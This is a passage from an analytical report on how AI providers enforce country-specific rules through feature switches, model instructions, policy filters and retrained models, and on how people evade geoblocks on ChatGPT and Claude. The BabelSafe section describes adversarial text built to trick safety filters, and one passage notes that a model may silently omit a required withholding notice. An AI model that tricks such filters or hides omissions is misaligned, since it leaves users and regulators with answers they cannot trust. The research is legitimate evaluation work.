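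Dong sells VPNs, but the point about private ones is sound, since a rented server abroad has an address that isn't on any list of commercial relays. Most teenagers may still not bother to set one up. Jones calls the policies "destined for failure" because governments can't close every workaround without more surveillance than liberal democracies will accept. That is probably true, but eSafety has asked only for reasonable steps, which is a much less demanding standard.

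The critics' argument about privacy is stronger. A site can detect that a visitor is using a VPN but not where the visitor is. To keep out minors in Utah who use VPNs, it has to block all VPN users or check all their ages, including that of an adult in Ohio who uses a VPN because of a stalker. Anyone who proves their age with an identity document gives up the anonymity the VPN was meant to provide.

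A strict VPN rule also weakens the legal case for state-by-state rules. Goldsmith and Volokh defend such rules by arguing that a service can limit each one to the state that made it. But under a strict VPN rule, a website is safest treating any visitor who hides their location as possibly in Utah, wherever in the world they are.

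## How is a model made to behave differently by country?

A location estimate affects a chatbot's behavior only if some part of the service uses it. Suppose a man in Chicago tells a general-purpose chatbot that he has panic attacks and asks it to act as his therapist. The provider's software correctly places him in Illinois from his IP address, and the provider's lawyers think the state's ban on AI therapy covers the conversation.

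His request now passes through several pieces of software. The app or website receives it and determines which features he gets. The service then adds his message to a longer text, which includes standing instructions he never sees, and sends it all to the model, which writes an answer. A filter may check his request before it reaches the model, the answer before it reaches him, or both. The provider can apply the Illinois rule at any of these points by switching off a feature, adding an instruction or a filter, or sending the request to a model it has trained differently. These options differ a good deal in price and reliability, and a provider can combine them.

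### Switching a feature off

A switch is a few lines of ordinary code that check whether the user's location is on a list and, if so, hide a feature. It costs almost nothing once the location lookup exists, and engineers can change the list within hours of a court order. The check doesn't use an AI model, so it always gives the same result for the same input. When a switch fails, it is usually because the location was wrong or the engineers left another way to reach the feature.

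But a switch is only useful where the law targets something the provider built as a separate feature, such as video editing or a chatbot character labelled "therapist". A conversation with a general chatbot can turn into therapy, often gradually. To prevent that with a switch alone, the provider would have to withdraw the whole chatbot from Illinois, including for people who want help with a spreadsheet.

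### Telling the model about the rule

The provider could instead add a few sentences to the standing instructions, telling the model that the user is in Illinois and that it should not provide therapy, but should offer general information and suggest a licensed professional. These sentences take minutes to write and add a little computation to each request. The provider can delete them the day the law changes, although careful testing would take longer.

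OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rulebook for how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. Fixed "root" rules come first, followed by OpenAI's system-level instructions, then those of developers who build on the model, and finally the user's. A country's rule fits at the system level, where OpenAI already allows for differences between products and between users of different ages. At that level, the Illinois instruction would in principle override a request from the man in Chicago but not a root rule, such as the ban on helping anyone create biological weapons.

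The ranking describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but they do not always follow it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons. Training can lag behind a change in the rules, and it can never cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in new situations.

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) tested written local rules in *Controllable Safety Alignment*. They began a model's instructions with a "safety config", a plain-language description of what a particular customer allowed and forbade. One config was for a book publisher in Arab and Islamic regions that wanted no alcoholic drinks in its stories. Asked for a story about a character who opens a bar, a small Llama model given the config and five worked examples still wrote about cold beer and wine. A model the researchers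 had trained to follow many kinds of config wrote about a bar that served juice, coffee and tea.

Zhang and colleagues gave models points for helpful answers within the rules, subtracted points for helpful answers that broke them, and gave refusals zero. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model of the time, did worse with more guidance, scoring 0.281 without the prompting method, 0.251 with it, and 0.222 when the researchers added five examples. That result is old, and OpenAI reports that its newer models follow its written rules more consistently than earlier ones did. The remedy is still of interest because one specially trained model can serve every country, with the provider changing only the text it gives the model.

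A model also has to recognise when a rule applies. *SafeWorld* (Yin, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,342 questions whose answers depend on the laws and customs of 50 countries. GPT-4-turbo had drafted the underlying rules, so it clearly held most of the information. But it did poorly on questions that only implied a rule, and some open-weight models were better at choosing the right kind of response. A much smaller model that Yin and colleagues trained on similar questions scored higher than GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, on all three of their measures.

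SafeWorld mostly tests models on the rules of a country mentioned in the question, wherever the user is. Some of its questions name no country, and a good answer has to list places where the conduct would cause trouble. A provider that can't locate its users could likewise tell everyone where something is illegal. That might work well for questions about drinking ages, but it would do little to satisfy the Illinois rule, which restricts the conversation itself.

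### Filters that read the rule

A filter can stop an answer even when the model has not followed its instructions. However, the provider has to run a second program on every message, which may delay the reply. Filters also miss some content they should block and block some that is harmless, such as the forum user's cartoon hen.

Many filters sort text into a fixed list of harms. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to control AI models while they run, lists four categories that customers of Google's cloud platform can adjust (hate speech, dangerous content, harassment and sexually explicit material). None of the four corresponds to therapy in Illinois or to insults against Turkey's president. To add a category, the filter's maker would normally have to collect examples and retrain the filter. Some newer filters, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, instead take a written policy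 along with the message and check whether the message breaks it, so the provider can edit the policy when the law changes.

*BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested filters on rules from 17 laws, bills and official guidelines in 13 countries. GPT-5 extracted the rules article by article in the original language. For each rule, AI models generated requests that broke it and very similar requests that did not. A harder set disguised the violations as professional or bureaucratic correspondence, and an attack set added text meant to trick the filter. The dataset also includes generated answers close to the line between lawful and unlawful. Five AI models labelled each item, and the researchers kept it only if at least four agreed. This left about 51,000 items, 20,000 of them for testing.

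The table gives results for six of the thirteen filters. An F1 score, which can be at most 1, is high only if a filter catches most violations and most of what it flags is a violation.

| Filter | Uses a written rule | Plain requests (F1) | Disguised requests (F1) | Answers (F1) | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabelGuard-7B | Yes | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 92% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | Yes | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 43% |
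| BabelGuard-1.5B | No | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 52% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | No | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | No | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 19% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | No | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0% |

Written rules seem to help a great deal. Both BabelGuard filters have an advantage because Zhao and colleagues built them and trained them on BabelSafe items. But gpt-oss-safeguard had no such training and still beat every filter that wasn't given a written rule, on both disguised requests and answers. OpenAI's general moderation tool caught almost nothing, probably because many of the rules concern conduct like skipping required human oversight, which a filter for hate or violence isn't designed to flag.

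Scores on answers matter most in Illinois, where the chatbot's reply may itself be the violation. BabelGuard-7B, the best filter, caught only 49% of the unlawful answers, though it wrongly flagged almost none of the lawful ones. On disguised requests, it caught 97% of violations but also flagged 19% of lawful requests, while gpt-oss-safeguard caught only 72% of violations but flagged almost no lawful requests.

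The researchers also gave the two policy-reading filters the exact rule at issue with each message. A real provider's software would first have to pick that rule out of all those that might apply to a user in Illinois. If it chose incorrectly, even an accurate filter would check the message against the wrong rule.

BabelSafe covers thirteen countries but fewer distinct bodies of law. The Dutch, German, Italian and Spanish parts all rest on the EU's AI Act alone, yet the extraction produced thirteen risk categories in Italian and nine in Spanish, so some of the variation between countries comes from the method. The Turkish part uses a draft bill and the Brazilian part a proposed law. The American part includes no state laws and uses a general risk framework and an executive order that the government has since revoked. Zhao and colleagues say that applying rules from an entirely unfamiliar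 legal system "remains an open problem". A provider faces roughly the same problem whenever another state passes a new kind of chatbot law.

### Training a separate model

The most expensive option is to give a country its own version of the model. Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI was working with G42, an AI conglomerate based in the United Arab Emirates, on a ChatGPT for the country's government. It would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might have restrictions on content. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

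Retraining a whole model for one country would cost too much, so OpenAI adjusts a finished model with further training, known as post-training. The provider still has to test and run an extra version, and probably repeat the work for each new model. The training can also change behavior it wasn't meant to change. For example, a model trained to refuse to provide therapy might become unhelpful to anyone who mentions a bad day.

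Training is a slow way to follow the law. OpenAI says it usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead. A provider that relied on training alone could easily miss a deadline like 1 January, when New York's October chatbot law takes effect. If a court later struck down one clause, the provider could delete the matching instruction or filter rule the same day, but removing a single rule from the trained model would be harder.

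A provider's ordinary model may not behave well enough to be used in every country without changes. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested 20 commercial models on 250 difficult prompts under ten written policies. Contreras works for Aymara, which sells the testing tool used in the study. The models' average scores ranged from 52.4% to 86.2%. They scored 95.7% on misinformation but only 24.3% on privacy and impersonation. The policies were the same for every country, so the study can't show whether a model would follow an Italian rule in Italy. It does suggest that a regulator can infer little about a model's behaviour on one subject from its good behaviour on another, and national laws differ on privacy.

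### One model, many products

Even if the provider makes the Illinois rule work in its own app, the man in Chicago may still be able to reach the same model through another company's wellness app. That app sends his messages to the provider through an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets one company's software use another's.

The rule may not apply when people reach the model through a different app. A switch in the provider's app doesn't affect the wellness app, and the provider may give API customers different standing instructions. Filters also vary. Ansari found that Amazon sells a filter that customers configure, Anthropic runs its own on its servers, and OpenAI offers developers a free moderation service that they have to call themselves. Only a rule trained into the model applies wherever the model is used, so it also affects people in Indiana unless the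 provider keeps a separate version for Illinois.

The API also hides the user's location. The provider usually receives the request from the wellness company's server, which may be in Virginia, and sees that server's IP address instead of the phone's. According to OpenAI, a model behind an API can't detect whether there is an end user separate from the developer. The wellness company is therefore in the best position to apply the Illinois rule. The provider can require this by contract, or ask the company to send the user's state with each request, but either way it has to trust the company.

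A company that delivers another company's model sometimes adds its own restrictions. When customers use Anthropic's models through Google's cloud, Google runs its own check for child abuse images on top of Anthropic's filters. Ansari concludes that a person can get different answers and refusals from one model depending on which service delivers it. This is an inference from the companies' documentation, not a test with real prompts, but it follows fairly directly from how the services work. A regulator who tests only the provider's app may therefore not learn how the model behaves in other services. Similarly, a ban on using Grok to undress people in images protects few people if it covers one of Grok's apps and leaves another open.

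### Which controls are ready, and against whom

Ansari rated twenty ways to control a model in use and found that fifteen build on methods already used in commercial products. These include output filters, limits on how much a customer can use, logs that link requests to accounts, and the power to suspend a customer. A second rater checked seven of the twenty and gave five of them the same rating.

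A control can be on sale and still be easy to defeat, so Ansari also rated each one against developers, users, people who retrain models, and deployers (whoever runs the service), with three levels of capability for each group. The fifteen controls are ready only if the deployer cooperates and the user has low to medium capability. Thirteen of the twenty controls are adequate against a low-capability user, six against a medium-capability user, and three against a highly capable one. None is adequate against a state that runs the service itself.

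Output filters are weaker than that summary implies, because Ansari rates them adequate only against users and deployers of low capability. That may be enough for the man in Chicago, who asked for help and isn't trying to trick the system. But filters can't constrain a provider that doesn't want to comply, because the provider controls the location lookup, the instructions and the filter, and can turn off all three. Anyone who downloads and runs an open-weight model becomes its deployer, and the original service's filters no longer apply.

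"Jurisdiction-bounded inference", one of the fifteen controls, mainly limits where the computation runs, though its name suggests a rule about what people in a jurisdiction receive. Inference means running a trained model to produce an answer. Anthropic, for example, lets customers choose between processing in the United States and processing anywhere. A hospital in Ohio might choose American processing to keep patient records in the country, but the answers would be the same either way. A provider could also process the Chicago request in Ireland and still apply Illinois law to the reply.

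Ansari puts OpenAI's list of supported countries under the same heading, and that list limits who may use the service. But most of the other examples concern where data and computers are located. A company can therefore truthfully advertise regional processing without changing any answers for people in the region.

### Whether users learn that something is missing

The *Model Spec* says that adapting a model to a place should not override its more binding principles, but it makes an exception for legal compliance. It also commits OpenAI to be open about significant changes that local laws require. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) says that if ChatGPT omits something for legal reasons, each response will state what type of information is missing and why, without revealing it. It says ChatGPT will also identify anything added.

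Albergotti reported that OpenAI planned to handle Emirati law this way in the ordinary ChatGPT, which will remain available in the UAE alongside the government's version. In a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, for example, someone who asks about gay rights might see a message that the request violates local law. People who see such a notice can look elsewhere for the missing information, and they also learn that a VPN might help.

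OpenAI promises in the same post that localisation "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". It's hard to see how the company can always keep both promises. If ChatGPT leaves out one side of a dispute because a government requires it, the balance of facts has changed, and a notice doesn't restore it. The notice is still useful because it stops readers from mistaking the censored answer for a complete one.

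OpenAI's commitment to notices covers only the products it offers directly to consumers. It encourages API developers and organisations that manage ChatGPT subscriptions to follow the same principles, but does not require them to. The version for the UAE government may fall outside the commitment, depending on how OpenAI classifies it. If it does, officials could use a chatbot tuned to the monarchy's politics without ever seeing a notice. OpenAI says people can always use its consumer products for a transparent experience, but they would first have to suspect that the version they were using left something out.

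Some methods also make it easier to guarantee that users are told when something is withheld. When a switch or a filter blocks something, the software can record the event and show a fixed message, as Google's did for the cartoon hen. When the rule is in the model's instructions or training, the model may have to write the notice itself. It can omit the notice, just as it can break the rule, and the user then sees an ordinary answer without being told that something was left out.

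## How many people get past location blocks, and what do the blocks still achieve?

Someone who gets past a location block looks to the provider like an ordinary user in another country, so the provider can't count these users directly from its own records. Researchers have to estimate the number from indirect evidence, such as searches for VPNs or signs of AI use in the vocabulary of scientific papers.

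Anyone measuring evasion also has to separate it from switching to another service and from quitting. Suppose a therapy app closes to its 1,000 users in Illinois. If 300 keep using it through a VPN, 500 move to a chatbot that doesn't apply the rule and 200 give up on AI therapy, the app will record 1,000 fewer users in Illinois, but only 200 people will have stopped doing what the law aims to prevent. Better VPN detection would not affect the 500 who moved to the other chatbot.

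### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy's 2023 block on ChatGPT is the nearest thing to a natural experiment on an AI service. The country's data protection authority announced the block on 31 March, and it lasted until 28 April. Neighbouring countries had no block, so economists could compare how behaviour changed in Italy and in those countries over the same days. Anything that affected all the countries alike, such as the approach of Easter, cancels out.

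In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to compare about 1,800 Italian programmers with 6,400 in Austria and France. The Italians' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days of the block and then recovered. Kreitmeir and Raschky attribute the drop to time spent looking for ways round the block.

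That 50% is the fall in the chance that a programmer published a new version of a program on a given day. Among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance was about 2.4%, and the block lowered it by 1.2 percentage points. Programmers who listed no organisation showed no clear change. Broader measures, such as the number of code changes, showed no significant fall in either group.

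The same economists later replaced the paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). They followed more than 36,000 programmers, added Spain to the comparison and used four working days on each side of the announcement. This time they found no significant effect on overall output, though Italians became less likely to close an "issue", meaning a reported bug or task, on a given day. Programmers with newer accounts, whom the economists treated as less experienced, were about 10% more likely to produce any output in the first two working days, and project owners accepted a larger share of their changes. The ChatGPT of early 2023 may have been giving beginners faulty code that they struggled to repair, or it may have been distracting them.

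*Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the block, estimated that productivity in Italy fell by 8.7% immediately afterwards. These results conflict on whether the block hurt Italian programmers, and none of them measures how many Italians went on using ChatGPT, which is what a regulator would most like to know.

There is better evidence that people looked for ways around the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italy with other EU countries and found that Google searches about VPNs jumped by 52 points on the first working day of the block and by an average of 21 points over the week. Google scales this index separately for each country and period, so the points don't measure the share of Italians who searched. The extra searches faded over the next three days. Kreitmeir and Raschky think this is because people had found a tool, but searches would also have faded if people had given up.

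The economists also looked at Tor, a network that hides the origin of a connection by passing it through several relays. Ordinary use hardly changed, but use of a harder-to-detect version rose by about a tenth. This increase is evidence of behaviour, whereas searches show only interest. But people use Tor for many things besides reaching ChatGPT, and the economists had no daily figures for VPN use.

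Evasion also distorts estimates of what a block does. *Beyond Code* points out that the usual comparison counts every Italian as blocked, including those who still had access. In a simple case, where evaders lose nothing:

measured effect = effect on people who lost access × share of people who lost access

The measured 8.7% fall in output is consistent with every affected programmer losing ChatGPT and output falling by 8.7%, or with half of them keeping it and output falling by 17.4% among the rest. The data don't show how many programmers kept access or how much output fell among those who lost it, so nobody can calculate the rate of evasion from lost output.

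Still, the block probably did cut some people off. If every programmer had regained access immediately and without difficulty, Italian output should have followed the Austrian and French pattern, but for some groups it didn't. Many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on their devices and networks, so evading the block may have been easier at home than at work. Some programmers also had less need to evade it, because GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, stayed available in Italy throughout.

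All of this evidence comes from a period of days, so it can't show whether evasion became routine by late April or what would have happened if Italy had kept the block for years.

### Scientists in countries without ChatGPT

OpenAI has never listed China, Russia or Iran among the countries where people may use ChatGPT, so they provide a longer test of location blocks. In the early versions, people needed an internet address and a phone number from a permitted country to open an account. China also restricts access from its side.

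In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) looked for signs of ChatGPT use in the abstracts of preprints, papers that scientists post online before publication. Early ChatGPT overused certain words, such as "delve". The researchers had it polish thousands of abstracts written before its release and trained a classifier to tell the originals from the polished versions. They then ran the classifier on newer preprints and compared papers whose authors all lacked legal access to ChatGPT with the rest.

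The classifier flagged between 2% and 4.5% of abstracts from before ChatGPT existed as machine-written, when the true figure was presumably close to zero. Detectors sometimes mistake the English of non-native speakers for a machine's, but this classifier's error rate was not significantly higher for countries without access.

The researchers estimated that by August 2023, authors had used ChatGPT in 22.3% of preprints from China, compared with 11.1% of those from countries with legal access. The table gives the average gap in use, adjusted for subject and month. A positive number means more use where OpenAI did not permit it.

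| Preprints compared | First ten weeks | Whole period, to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and medicine | 0.0 points | +7.9 points |
| Computing, physics, mathematics and related fields | −2.1 points (not significant) | +2.2 points |
| Asian countries where English is not an official language | −0.7 points (not significant) | +2.2 points |

Bao and colleagues conclude that the restriction was ineffective in science. They show that it failed to keep ChatGPT out of Chinese laboratories, but it is harder to say whether it reduced use. Chinese scientists might have used ChatGPT even more if they could have opened it freely, because they need to publish in English and a tool that polishes English is more useful to them than to native speakers.

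The researchers address this in the last row of the table. Scientists in South Korea and China have similar reasons to want help with English, and use was still no lower where the service was barred. The comparison is sensible, but the two countries differ in many other ways, including how hard universities push people to publish. The early figures don't add much, because the classifier flagged so few abstracts in those ten weeks that even a restriction that halved use might not have shown up.

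Another problem with the later figures is that some of the text may have come from other models. China's first major legal chatbot, Baidu's Ernie Bot, opened to the public at the end of August 2023. Use in China was already high before then, and other Western chatbots had much the same restrictions as ChatGPT, so the use of other models is unlikely to explain the gap up to that summer, though it could explain part of the gap afterwards.

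Over 80% of the preprints from countries without access came from China, so the study provides much less evidence about Russia or Iran. Scientists are also better with computers than most people and had a strong professional reason to persist, and the researchers warn that other workers may be less determined. A block could work far better against casual use of a chatbot.

### Claude in China

Providers have become stricter since 2023, Anthropic most of all. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic admitted that companies from unsupported regions such as China were still using its models, for instance through subsidiaries in other countries. It extended its ban to any business more than 50% owned by companies from those regions, wherever the business operates, according to RTÉ. Anthropic cites national security, arguing that a Chinese-controlled company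 could have to share data or help China's intelligence services.

Nine months later, people in China were still getting past the restrictions. University of Georgia's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, a repost of a June 2026 Wired article, describes a thriving underground trade in accounts and in access that intermediaries buy abroad and resell. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model that month, people in China posted their impressions of it almost immediately. Academics and engineers at several Chinese technology companies told Wired that they preferred Claude to domestic models for writing code. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab estimated that the Chinese models were six to nine months behind.

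Large firms got around the restrictions, as well as hobbyists. The Financial Times reported in July that these firms included Ant Financial and ByteDance, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem*. This broke Anthropic's terms of service but no American or Chinese law, according to The Free Press Journal's account of the same report. By October the resale market had expanded rapidly, according to IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026).

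The most reliable figures come from Anthropic's own filing for its stock market listing. *Claude封号简史* ("A brief history of Claude account bans"; 袁, 2026) reports that 5 to 7% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to have broken its rules. That is between $1.65 billion and $2.31 billion, out of about $33 billion. Anthropic also banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of the year.

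Both numbers cover every kind of breach, from fraud to dangerous requests, and the filing doesn't separate out location, so neither is a rate of evasion. The revenue figure also misses evaders whom Anthropic hasn't caught. The ban figure counts accounts, and one determined person can go through many. 袁 mentions a new account that lasted one minute.

The revenue figure does show an awkward incentive, because a provider that enforces its location rules gives up paying customers. In 2026, Chinese users noticed that Claude had added a simplified Chinese interface and payment through UnionPay, China's main card network, and some joked that the company finally wanted their money. But these features also suit Chinese speakers in places where Claude is available, so they are weak evidence of Anthropic's intentions. Its bans and identity checks suggest that it isn't trying to attract customers in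 China.

### Who gets caught by stricter enforcement

Tighter checks make evasion harder, but they also shut out people who aren't evading anything. In October 2026, *Anthropic массово блокирует аккаунты Claude за VPN* (Jin, 2026), a Russian article on mass account bans over VPN use, reported that users in Russia were losing accounts too, though Anthropic had announced no change of policy. Later that month, *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (Tech Times UK, 2026) described holders of Russian passports who lost their accounts after identity checks, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, where Claude is available.

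Anthropic's policy that took effect on 12 November depends on the user's location and a company's ownership. But some users said their accounts were closed after they verified themselves with Chinese passports, while others still had access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access*. Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality caused the suspensions. If it did, the company was wrongly treating a passport as evidence of the user's location.

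Appeals give a rough idea of how often bans are mistaken. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 bans, about one for every nine appeals. The true error rate could be well above or below that, since most people who lose an account never appeal, either because they know why they lost it or because they don't expect an answer. One user in mainland China, who had spent a year preparing for a ban over location, lost the account because Claude's system classified the user as under 18.

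Location blocks can fail entirely when a rule depends on nationality. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of its most advanced models, including to foreign nationals. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 worldwide within days of releasing it. A block on foreign internet addresses would not have stopped a French citizen in Boston from using the model.

### Some stop and some move

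The Next Web's *JPMorgan cuts off Anthropic access for Hong Kong staff* reported in June 2026 that the bank had removed Claude from the tools those staff may use. A bank has licences, auditors and a legal department, and it gains little by breaking a supplier's terms to keep a coding assistant. Its employees could presumably have got round the restriction as easily as a Chinese physicist could, but they might have lost their jobs for it. They may well use another approved AI tool instead, in which case the restriction only changed which AI they use.

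The co-founder of an AI startup in Beijing lost access to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in the week after Anthropic began asking some customers for identity documents. The founder didn't know whether the new rule was the reason. By the weekend, according to The Information, the founder was using OpenAI's Codex instead, although OpenAI also bars customers in China. Anthropic's enforcement therefore removed one improper user from its own service without reducing the number of people in China using advanced American AI.

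Competitors encourage blocked users to switch to their models. After OpenAI restricted access for Chinese developers in 2024, Alibaba offered them free usage and low prices to move to its Qwen model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI*. Governments and companies may disagree about whether this means the block failed. It succeeds if the aim is to deny Chinese firms the best American models, at least until Qwen catches up, but it achieves nothing if the aim is to prevent a harm that any capable model can cause.

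The popularity of Chinese models is a poor measure of how many users location blocks have pushed toward them. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a platform that gives access to many companies' models, all came from Chinese firms. But demand for Chinese models there had already overtaken demand for American ones before Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. Many customers choose Chinese models because they are cheap, including in developing countries with no location block to avoid.

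### What a jump in VPN downloads can tell

VPN figures get the most attention whenever a new block starts. After Britain began requiring age checks for online pornography in July 2025, VPN apps quickly climbed the download charts, and many people took this as proof that the checks had failed.

A percentage rise in VPN downloads is a poor measure of the share of people who evade a location block. If an app normally gets 1,000 British downloads a day and gets 15,000 on the day a rule starts, the company can truthfully announce a rise of 1,400%. If ten million people in Britain visit the affected sites, the 14,000 extra downloads equal 0.14% of that number. Other VPN companies will have gained users too, and the rise may last for weeks, but calculating the share still requires knowing how many people visit the sites.

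Download counts can overstate evasion, because people try several apps, delete them, or install one after the news makes them think about privacy. Some are adults who could pass an age check but don't want to give their identity document to a pornography site. They do evade the check, but the law was never meant to keep them out. Because the total combines adults and minors, a regulator can't use it to find out how many fifteen-year-olds evade the check.

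VPN downloads can also understate how many people get past a block. Someone who already had a VPN for work or foreign television doesn't need to download one, and someone who buys access from a reseller may never use a VPN. The Chinese trade in Claude accounts would mostly not show up in app-store charts.

These figures don't capture displacement at all, meaning users who switch to services that don't comply. Most popular adult sites in Australia now check ages, but a teenager can visit one that doesn't. Better evidence would follow the same people before and after a rule starts, and would record which other services they use as well as whether they have a VPN. Without that evidence, researchers can at least track interest in compliant services, non-compliant services and VPNs. A fall in interest in compliant services means little if interest in non-compliant ones has risen as much.

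### Demand matters as much as difficulty

Studies of older kinds of block help explain why evasion is common in some places and rare in others. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Chen and Yang gave randomly chosen internet users in China a way to reach censored websites. According to Kreitmeir and Raschky's summary, access alone did not increase people's demand for uncensored information. Their knowledge and beliefs changed only when the researchers also encouraged them to use that access. China's blocks evidently worked on many of these people partly because they had little interest in the censored websites.

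By contrast, Hobbs and Roberts found in 2018 that more people started using tools to get round censorship when China suddenly blocked Instagram. Instagram's users had friends and photographs on the service, so they felt the loss immediately. Similarly, programmers in Italy had built ChatGPT into their work before the authority acted. A state may therefore meet less resistance if it blocks a service before residents come to depend on it. This inference rests on only a few cases, and a famous service can attract demand where it has never been available, as Claude has in China.

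Similarly, Bao and colleagues summarise research on music and book piracy as suggesting that restrictions are unlikely to eliminate illegal copying but may make it troublesome enough to discourage casual users. Those users can pay for the song or book instead, while many blocked AI users can switch to another chatbot within seconds for free.

### Does a rule have to be perfect?

Lawyers debated this before any of the data existed. Johnson and Post, who doubted that governments could stop messages at their borders, predicted in *Law and Borders* (1996) that law tied to territory would increasingly fail online. Jack Goldsmith replied in *Against Cyberanarchy* (1998) that they were asking too much of law, because an imperfect rule can still work if it makes the forbidden act difficult or risky enough that fewer people do it.

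Chinese scientists' use of ChatGPT is good evidence for Johnson and Post. Nearly a year after its release, a restriction backed by both OpenAI and the Chinese state had not kept their use below the level in permitted countries. JPMorgan's staff in Hong Kong are better evidence for Goldsmith, as are the Chinese internet users who had a free way around censorship but showed little interest in using it. On the whole, Goldsmith's general argument is stronger, because a regulator rarely needs everyone to obey.

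However, location blocks become easier to evade over time. At first each person has to find a way around the block alone, but then someone starts selling a workaround, and later users need only money. That happened with ChatGPT soon after its launch and with Claude on a larger scale. Anthropic has responded by going after the resellers as well as individual users. The University of Georgia's repost quotes a company spokesperson who says it works to detect and disrupt the networks that supply China. On Goldsmith's view, this strategy is sound because a few resellers are easier to find than their thousands of customers, but the market's growth through October suggests that Anthropic was not succeeding.

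Goldsmith's standard is also harder to meet when a few evaders can do most of the damage. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using Claude to train rival models. According to 袁, the company counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Discouraging a million students in Shanghai would do nothing to prevent that. An Illinois law meant to keep ordinary people from relying on a chatbot for therapy is closer to the case Goldsmith had in mind, because most of those people won't go to much trouble to get around a block. Even if evasion is difficult, though, they can still switch to another chatbot.

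## What happens when a model can be downloaded?

A blocked user may switch to a chatbot that runs on their own computer. Suppose the man in Chicago who wanted an AI therapist downloads an open-weight model to his laptop and turns off the Wi-Fi. The model still works, and because no company receives his messages, only he could apply the Illinois rule.

According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, the company cannot see what people type into downloaded copies of its Llama models, or the models' answers, unless someone sends them to Meta or publishes them.

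Many people use open-weight models through a host, a company that runs a copy on its own servers and sells access. A host receives every request and can check locations as OpenAI can. But one model may have many hosts, and each would have to apply the Illinois rule separately. Meta names twelve hosts for Llama, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and says there are many others.

### Licences that leave countries out

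A developer can still put a location rule in the licence, the terms on which people may use the file. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) withholds rights in the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. This restriction does not apply to people who only use a product built on the models.

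Under Meta's licence, a freelance developer in Lyon cannot build an app on Llama 4's multimodal models, but an American company can build the same app with engineers in its Paris office and sell it to people in Lyon. An EU resident who works for that company can use the model for work but not for a personal project. The exclusion therefore doesn't keep the model's answers away from Europeans. Meta may have intended it to reduce its own exposure to European law, though that is a guess.

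Tencent, the Chinese technology company, instead excludes some territories from its licences. The licence that Tencent (2025) attached to its image generator, Hunyuan Image 3.0, opens with a notice that the agreement does not apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea. The terms Tencent (2025) set for an earlier model, Hunyuan 3D 2.0, carry the same notice and add that anyone who uses the model accepts the agreement. A user in Seoul would therefore be accepting an agreement that does not apply there. The most likely reading is that this user has no permission to use the model. Tencent would then probably have to sue for breach of copyright rather than breach of contract, and lawyers dispute whether copyright covers a file of numbers produced by training.

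A licence is a private agreement, so normally only the company that grants it can enforce it. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* is granted by Meta's Irish subsidiary to users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, and by the American parent company to everyone else. A regulator, or a person harmed by the app, would need a separate law to act against the developer in Lyon. Meta provides an email address for reporting unlicensed use, but it has little to gain from suing a hobbyist. The licence probably has more effect on large European firms, whose lawyers read such terms before the firm installs a model.

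A website that distributes a model file can check a user's location only once, at the download, whereas a hosted service can check it with every request. Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* reports that when Llama 3.2 came out, its multimodal versions carried a notice on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, that Meta had disallowed access in the EU. Anyone who downloads the file through a VPN, or copies it from a friend, can keep using it indefinitely.

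Nobody has published a good count of use in the excluded places. Tencent reported more than three million downloads of its 3D models from Hugging Face, without saying where they went. Other people can also repost the files, and at least one other Hugging Face account has a copy of Hunyuan 3D 2.0, including Tencent's *Usage and Legal Notices* (2025). The licences make some people hesitate. In the forum post *Hunyuan License?*, Arunderan asked whether someone living in the EU could use Tencent's video model at all, let alone publish the results.

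Tencent does business in Europe through Tencent Cloud's European arm, which supplies a hosted 3D generator to CGTrader, an online marketplace for 3D models. Tencent may prefer to keep control of its models where regulation is strict, or it may earn more from a hosted service than from a free download.

### Rules inside the weights

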